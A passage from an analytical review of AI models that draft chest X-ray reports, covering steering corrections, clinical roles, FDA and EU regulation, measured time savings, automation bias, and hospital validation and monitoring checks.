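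Retraining also takes more compute. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues put their whole procedure for RadVLM at about 27 GPU-hours, compared with about 350 for reinforcement learning on the same model. Steering adds less than 5% to the time needed to write a report. It can also be combined with reinforcement learning, since it raised the scores of CheXOne, which had already been trained that way.

### What a safe correction must show

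None of these studies provides enough evidence to use steering on patients' reports. A hospital should ask for at least three things:

- **A gain for each finding on new patients.** An average can rise while the model still misses every pneumothorax. The comparison should be with the unsteered model at its best threshold, and the gain should disappear when random vectors or blank films take the place of the real ones.
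- **No new errors elsewhere.** Radiologists should compare drafts before and after the edit, including the findings it was not meant to touch. RadVLM's 1,112 extra false findings would have been invisible in its GREEN score. Showing with 95% confidence that an edit spoils fewer than 1% of correct answers again takes 299 of them without a failure.
- **Stability after updates.** New weights can change what a direction means, so the hospital must repeat the tests after every update to the model, and after changes to the prompt or the scanner. New patients alone can be enough to break a result. A linear probe that Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues fitted to MedGemma-27B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.792 on their original test films and 0.458 on a separate group of patients from the same collection.

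## What clinical use requires

A model that is too unreliable for one hospital job may be safe enough for another, because jobs differ in which errors could harm the patient and who has a chance to catch them first.

### Four roles

The least risky role for a model is comparing a radiologist's finished report with the film and pointing out possible disagreements. If the model misses a pneumothorax, the patient is no worse off than without it, unless the radiologist reads less carefully because a check will follow. A false alarm can do more direct harm by persuading the radiologist to add a finding that isn't there. The radiologist, who has already formed an opinion of the film, can catch that error by looking at it again.

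When a model drafts the report, the radiologist who signs it may read the draft before forming an opinion. Missed or invented findings can harm the patient if the radiologist accepts the draft, and usually no one else can catch them. Missed findings are harder to notice because the draft has no sentence about them to question.

Triage software moves films with suspected urgent findings to the front of the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared one such product for pneumothorax and pleural effusion, according to AuntMinnie's *Envisionit receives FDA clearance for Radify system*. If the software misses a pneumothorax, the film isn't moved up, and a radiologist may not read it for hours. Until then, only the doctor treating the patient is likely to notice the pneumothorax. False alarms can also cause delays by pushing urgent films back.

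A vision-language model is riskiest when no one checks its reports before they reach the patient's doctor. Errors may then go unnoticed until the patient gets worse or has another scan. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* argues that fully automated models are not yet reliable enough for this role.

This ranking is approximate. Triage software that only reorders the queue may be safer than a draft that a tired radiologist signs without reading closely. Safety also depends on who reads the draft. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that Hartford HealthCare planned to test a drafting tool in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Doctors there could act on a draft before a radiologist has reviewed it.

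### What the FDA has authorised

Most AI imaging products reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In September 2026, DeepHealth obtained this clearance for Chest XRay, which it built on a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks). The software detects and marks nodules, consolidation, and abnormalities in the pleural space and around the heart and the roots of the lungs, according to *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). It does not draft reports, and *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes its cleared use as adjunctive, meaning that it supports a radiologist's own reading. The clearance is therefore weak evidence of whether the FDA would accept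 a model that writes reports.

Three companies have announced a breakthrough designation for software that drafts chest X-ray reports. Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced one in March 2026 for Cognita CXR, a vision-language model. Aidoc (2026) announced another in June for First Read. That designation covers only four life-threatening findings, although the product analyses chest films more broadly. Harrison.ai announced the third in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). All three companies describe their products as investigational.

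According to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, a breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the agency and priority review. A company can request it before submitting any application to sell the device, and the designation does not itself clear the device for sale. By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorised 210 of the devices for sale (16%). That share understates how many will eventually be authorised, because some designations are recent.

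Authorisation doesn't guarantee strong clinical evidence either. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that a notable number of breakthrough devices came through the 510(k) route, which typically requires no clinical trials, and that about one in ten authorised breakthrough devices has been recalled.

The available records show no cleared product that drafts reports directly from chest films. The FDA's list of authorised breakthrough devices, which runs to the end of June 2026, includes an Aidoc tool for triaging CT scans and Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise, but not Cognita CXR or First Read. The FDA also keeps a list of AI-enabled devices, but it warns that the list is incomplete, so a product's absence is weak evidence that it lacks authorisation. A government spokesperson's statement to MedTech Dive in September 2026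 is stronger evidence, because it said that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device.

Whether that statement holds depends on what counts as a generative device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, notes that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, in December 2025. It describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. UpDoc follows up with patients between visits and does not read radiographs, so its clearance doesn't change the position on drafting reports.

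Hospitals can still encounter AI drafts through research studies or by buying software that assembles text from other models' findings. Palmer reports that radiology practices already use the unauthorised tools in studies approved by ethics boards. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a product of the second kind, which collects findings from AI models that the practice has chosen and puts them into each radiologist's template. A hospital can test each of these detection models separately, but the draft can still omit any finding that none of them covers.

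### The FDA's proposals for generative devices

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI medical devices. The paper is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could be months or years away.

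The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm a wrong output could cause. Sentences in the same draft report could fall in different places on this grid. A sentence about an old rib fracture gives information that would do little harm if wrong, while a recommendation to drain a pneumothorax directs an urgent action. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is asking whether use by generalists instead of specialists changes the risk, which is directly relevant to trials in emergency departments.

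Before a device goes on sale, its manufacturer would run benchmark tests and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. Options for this confirmation include testing on past cases, a prospective study, and shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but staff don't see its output. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA may sometimes judge the human and the AI as a team. That would suit report drafting, since measuring the draft's accuracy and the radiologist's separately doesn't show how often the two together send out a wrong report.

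The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device manufacturers, strongly favours this because a study before launch covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs but has been reluctant to make them.

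The exchange could miss errors in report drafting. If the hospital learns of errors mainly from radiologists' corrections, it will not learn of a pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed. The discussion paper proposes that independent clinicians review samples of real cases. Their reviews could find such errors, but only if they look at the films and are not influenced by the finished reports.

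### Europe

Manufacturers in the European Union need a CE mark, which indicates that a device meets EU requirements. Detection software with this mark is already widely used. Imaging Technology News reports that the European version of DeepHealth's software is used for more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on another CE-marked product, used in 41 hospitals in Central and Eastern Europe. The software analysed 494,688 routine chest films between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists reviewed the films, and an outside panel also reviewed those the software had flagged. They selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up, which led to 209 new cancer diagnoses, about one for every 20. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how many of these cancers the radiologists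 would have found anyway. The chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech AI company, presented the results.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of diagnostic AI, which it classes as high-risk, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains. The required oversight depends on the system's risk and autonomy, so the Act does not necessarily require a radiologist to read every film. Europe has allowed a narrow form of autonomous reading since 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink. This software reports films on which it confidently finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. The harmful error in this design is a false "normal", because no radiologist would routinely see the film. A CE mark for such a narrow task does not show that a vision-language model can safely write reports unsupervised.

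### Time saved in practice

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested AI-drafted reports in live practice at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, which had built its own model. They compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists interpreted with a draft to the same number interpreted without one. About four fifths of those read with a draft were chest films. Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI boosts radiologist productivity by 15% at Northwestern Medicine*, reported an average time of 159.8 seconds with a draft and 189.2 seconds without. That is a saving of 15.5%, or about 98 hours over the 11,980 radiographs.

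This was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, so differences in the films or the radiologists could explain part of the saving. Twelve radiologists read chest films with drafts. The median was 202 films each, but the busiest quarter each read at least 938, so the result may depend heavily on a few frequent users.

The study also found no loss of quality in a peer review of 800 radiographs. This is reassuring about common errors, but a sample of that size can miss rare ones. Even if the reviewers had found no dangerous misses in 800 reports written with drafts, the true rate could be as high as about one in 270.

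In a separate part of the study, the model screened 97,651 radiographs for clinically significant, unexpected pneumothoraces, with a recall of 72.7% and a specificity of 99.9%. It probably raised only 50 to 150 false alarms, but it missed more than a quarter of the cases. It could help some patients sooner as an extra alert. However, a hospital could not safely use it to decide which radiographs can wait.

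Manufacturers report time savings from 18% for Cognita CXR to 49% for Harrison.ai's drafts. The 49% figure comes from a pilot reader study (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). Neither company says it measured its figure in routine practice. The 15.5% saving at Northwestern is probably a better guide to what a hospital should expect, although a newer model might save more.

### Errors kept, caught and introduced

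An AI draft could also improve the report. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists separately reported each patient's film, one with a draft from the Janus-Pro-CXR model and one without. A senior radiologist then reviewed the reports before the hospital issued a final version. Reports written with the draft had a mean quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others. Their scores also varied less (a standard deviation of 0.50 against 0.80), which suggests that the drafts may have helped most by preventing poor reports. Having both groups read the same films makes the comparison strong. But because of the senior review, the study is not evidence for letting juniors issue AI-assisted reports on their own.

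The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a comparison of unedited AI chest radiograph reports with reports by radiologists. Each set of reports received 8,580 ratings.

| Outcome | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| False finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Missed finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |

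The gap is small, but several ratings could concern the same film, so 8,580 overstates the amount of independent evidence. The table also does not show how serious the errors were. The review prints a count of 1,527 beside the 11.3%, but 1,527 of 8,580 is 17.8%. The count matches the one for findings that radiologists missed, so it may be a copying error.

A draft can help if the AI and the radiologist tend to miss different findings. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 types of finding. This measures how many errors a draft could correct, but radiologists may correct fewer in practice because they may reject correct suggestions. It also doesn't count findings that a radiologist would have noticed without the draft but overlooks because the draft omits them.

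An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 200 of 1,000 findings, and the draft includes 126 of those 200 but omits 150 of the 800 the radiologist would have caught. If the radiologist accepts every correct suggestion and still notices all 150 omitted findings, only 74 findings are missed. The total rises to 149 if the radiologist overlooks half of the 150, and to 224 if the radiologist overlooks them all, which is more than the 200 missed without a draft.

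Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
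|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm from bad advice, because it is measured against performance with good advice rather than with none. A mammogram rating is also a simpler output than a chest report. Still, the result is a serious warning about relying on a radiologist's signature as the main safeguard.

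The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Labelling a draft as AI-generated may therefore give little protection alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, and giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance may help. For chest reports, this could mean telling radiologists the model's recall for each urgent finding instead of a single overall accuracy figure.

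A hospital could also ask radiologists to record their own opinion on a few urgent findings before they see the draft. An omission in the draft would then be less likely to influence them, but the draft would save them less time.

### What evidence from hidden states could add

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Results from the model's hidden states could support that argument. Comparing a probe with the Yes/No margin can suggest whether to address missed findings with a new threshold or more training. Sparse autoencoder features can point to shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. Once the product is in use, a hidden-state monitor could rank sentences for review, although most of its alarms would be false if errors were rare.

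Probing a model's internal representations cannot replace testing its reports. A probe may detect a pneumothorax that is missing from the report, and the patient's doctor receives only the report.

The main practical obstacle to using internal evidence is access. A hospital that uses a commercial model usually receives only text and perhaps token probabilities, and a manufacturer that builds on another company's model may be in the same position. Open models such as MAIRA-2 and MedGemma are exceptions. For most commercial products, only the company that trained the model could supply internal evidence, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

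The evidence also goes out of date when the model changes. A monitor trained on MAIRA-2's hidden states failed on CheXagent, so a manufacturer would have to retest its monitor after every model update. It could include this test in a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it may make without a new application to the FDA. If another company supplies the model, the manufacturer also needs a way to know when the model is updated. Innolitics recommends negotiating a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes.

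No regulator is known to require evidence from hidden states. In a discussion paper, the FDA proposes ten elements for benchmark tests, including calibration, consistency across repeated runs and performance in different groups of patients, all of which concern a device's behaviour. The FDA also proposes evaluating "the final user-facing device, as configured", not the underlying model alone.

Two of the FDA's proposals could still allow for evidence about a model's internal representations. The agency asks whether automated supervisors could help with monitoring and how to evaluate them, which would apply to hidden-state monitors. It also proposes confidential files in which developers could describe their models to the agency. The suggested contents include training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Developers could add such evidence, but filing would be voluntary.

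### Checks that need no internal access

A hospital can run most of the important tests by choosing the inputs and examining the outputs. The table combines methods from research on these models with the FDA's proposals.

| Check | What the hospital does | Problem it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity for each finding | Tests local films with checked labels, and separates pneumothoraces with and without a drain | A model that never reports a pneumothorax | Findings too rare to sample |
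| Image swap | Keeps the prompt and changes the film | Answers that come from the text | Shortcuts visible on the film |
| Missing image | Sends a blank film or none | A normal report after a failed transfer | Errors on real films |
| Shadow deployment | Runs the model on live cases without showing staff the output | Problems with local patients, scanners or software | The draft's influence on radiologists |
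| Reader test | Gives radiologists drafts with planted errors, away from patient care | Over-reliance | Behaviour under normal workload |
| Drift monitoring | Repeats stored tests and reviews samples of new cases | Changes in the model or the patients | Rare errors, unless samples are large |

Local validation matters because the usual tests before sale may not predict how a model performs in a particular hospital. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports the FDA's view that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical conditions.

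The precision with which a local test measures recall depends on how many films show the finding. With 100 such films and a measured recall of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. For a finding that appears on one film in 1,000, a hospital would need about 100,000 consecutive films to collect 100 positives. Drafts may mention thousands of different findings, and Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. Hospitals therefore have to start with the findings where a miss or a false alarm would do the most harm.

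Monitoring runs into the same problem. Suppose that recall for pneumothorax falls from 90% to 80%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of films with a pneumothorax that it needs is approximately:

*n = [(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69*

If clinicians review 50 random films a week and 2% show a pneumothorax, they will see about one a week and would need about 16 months to detect the fall. Running the model again on 70 stored films with a pneumothorax could reveal a faulty update the same day. But stored films can't reveal a problem caused by a new scanner or a change in the patients, so a hospital needs both methods.

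It is not settled who is responsible for this work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience they do not always do so. The hospital and vendor should agree before deployment on who will run each test, who will pay for the labels and what result would stop use of the model.

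### Are these checks enough?

There is a good case for relying on output tests alone. Errors and omissions in reports harm patients, and these tests measure them directly. They also cover the whole product, including the prompt and the software around the model, and can be used to compare products whose internals are secret. So far, internal methods have not shown a clear practical advantage. A monitor that used only text matched one that used MAIRA-2's hidden states, and changing MedGemma's threshold for pneumonia worked as well as steering it.

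The argument against relying on local validation is that a hospital can test only the situations it thinks of and can collect enough films for. A model that relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax may do well in local validation if most local patients with the condition already have a drain. It could then fail on a new patient with an untreated pneumothorax, for whom the report matters most. Repeating the same test every month would not expose the problem.

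Output tests can find this shortcut if someone thinks to test films with and without a drain separately. Internal methods could help find shortcuts that nobody suspects, such as the printed text and image borders that Fel and colleagues' agent flagged. A manufacturer that found such features could cover the text or crop the border, run the product again and see whether its reports changed. A hospital could repeat that test without access to the model's hidden states.
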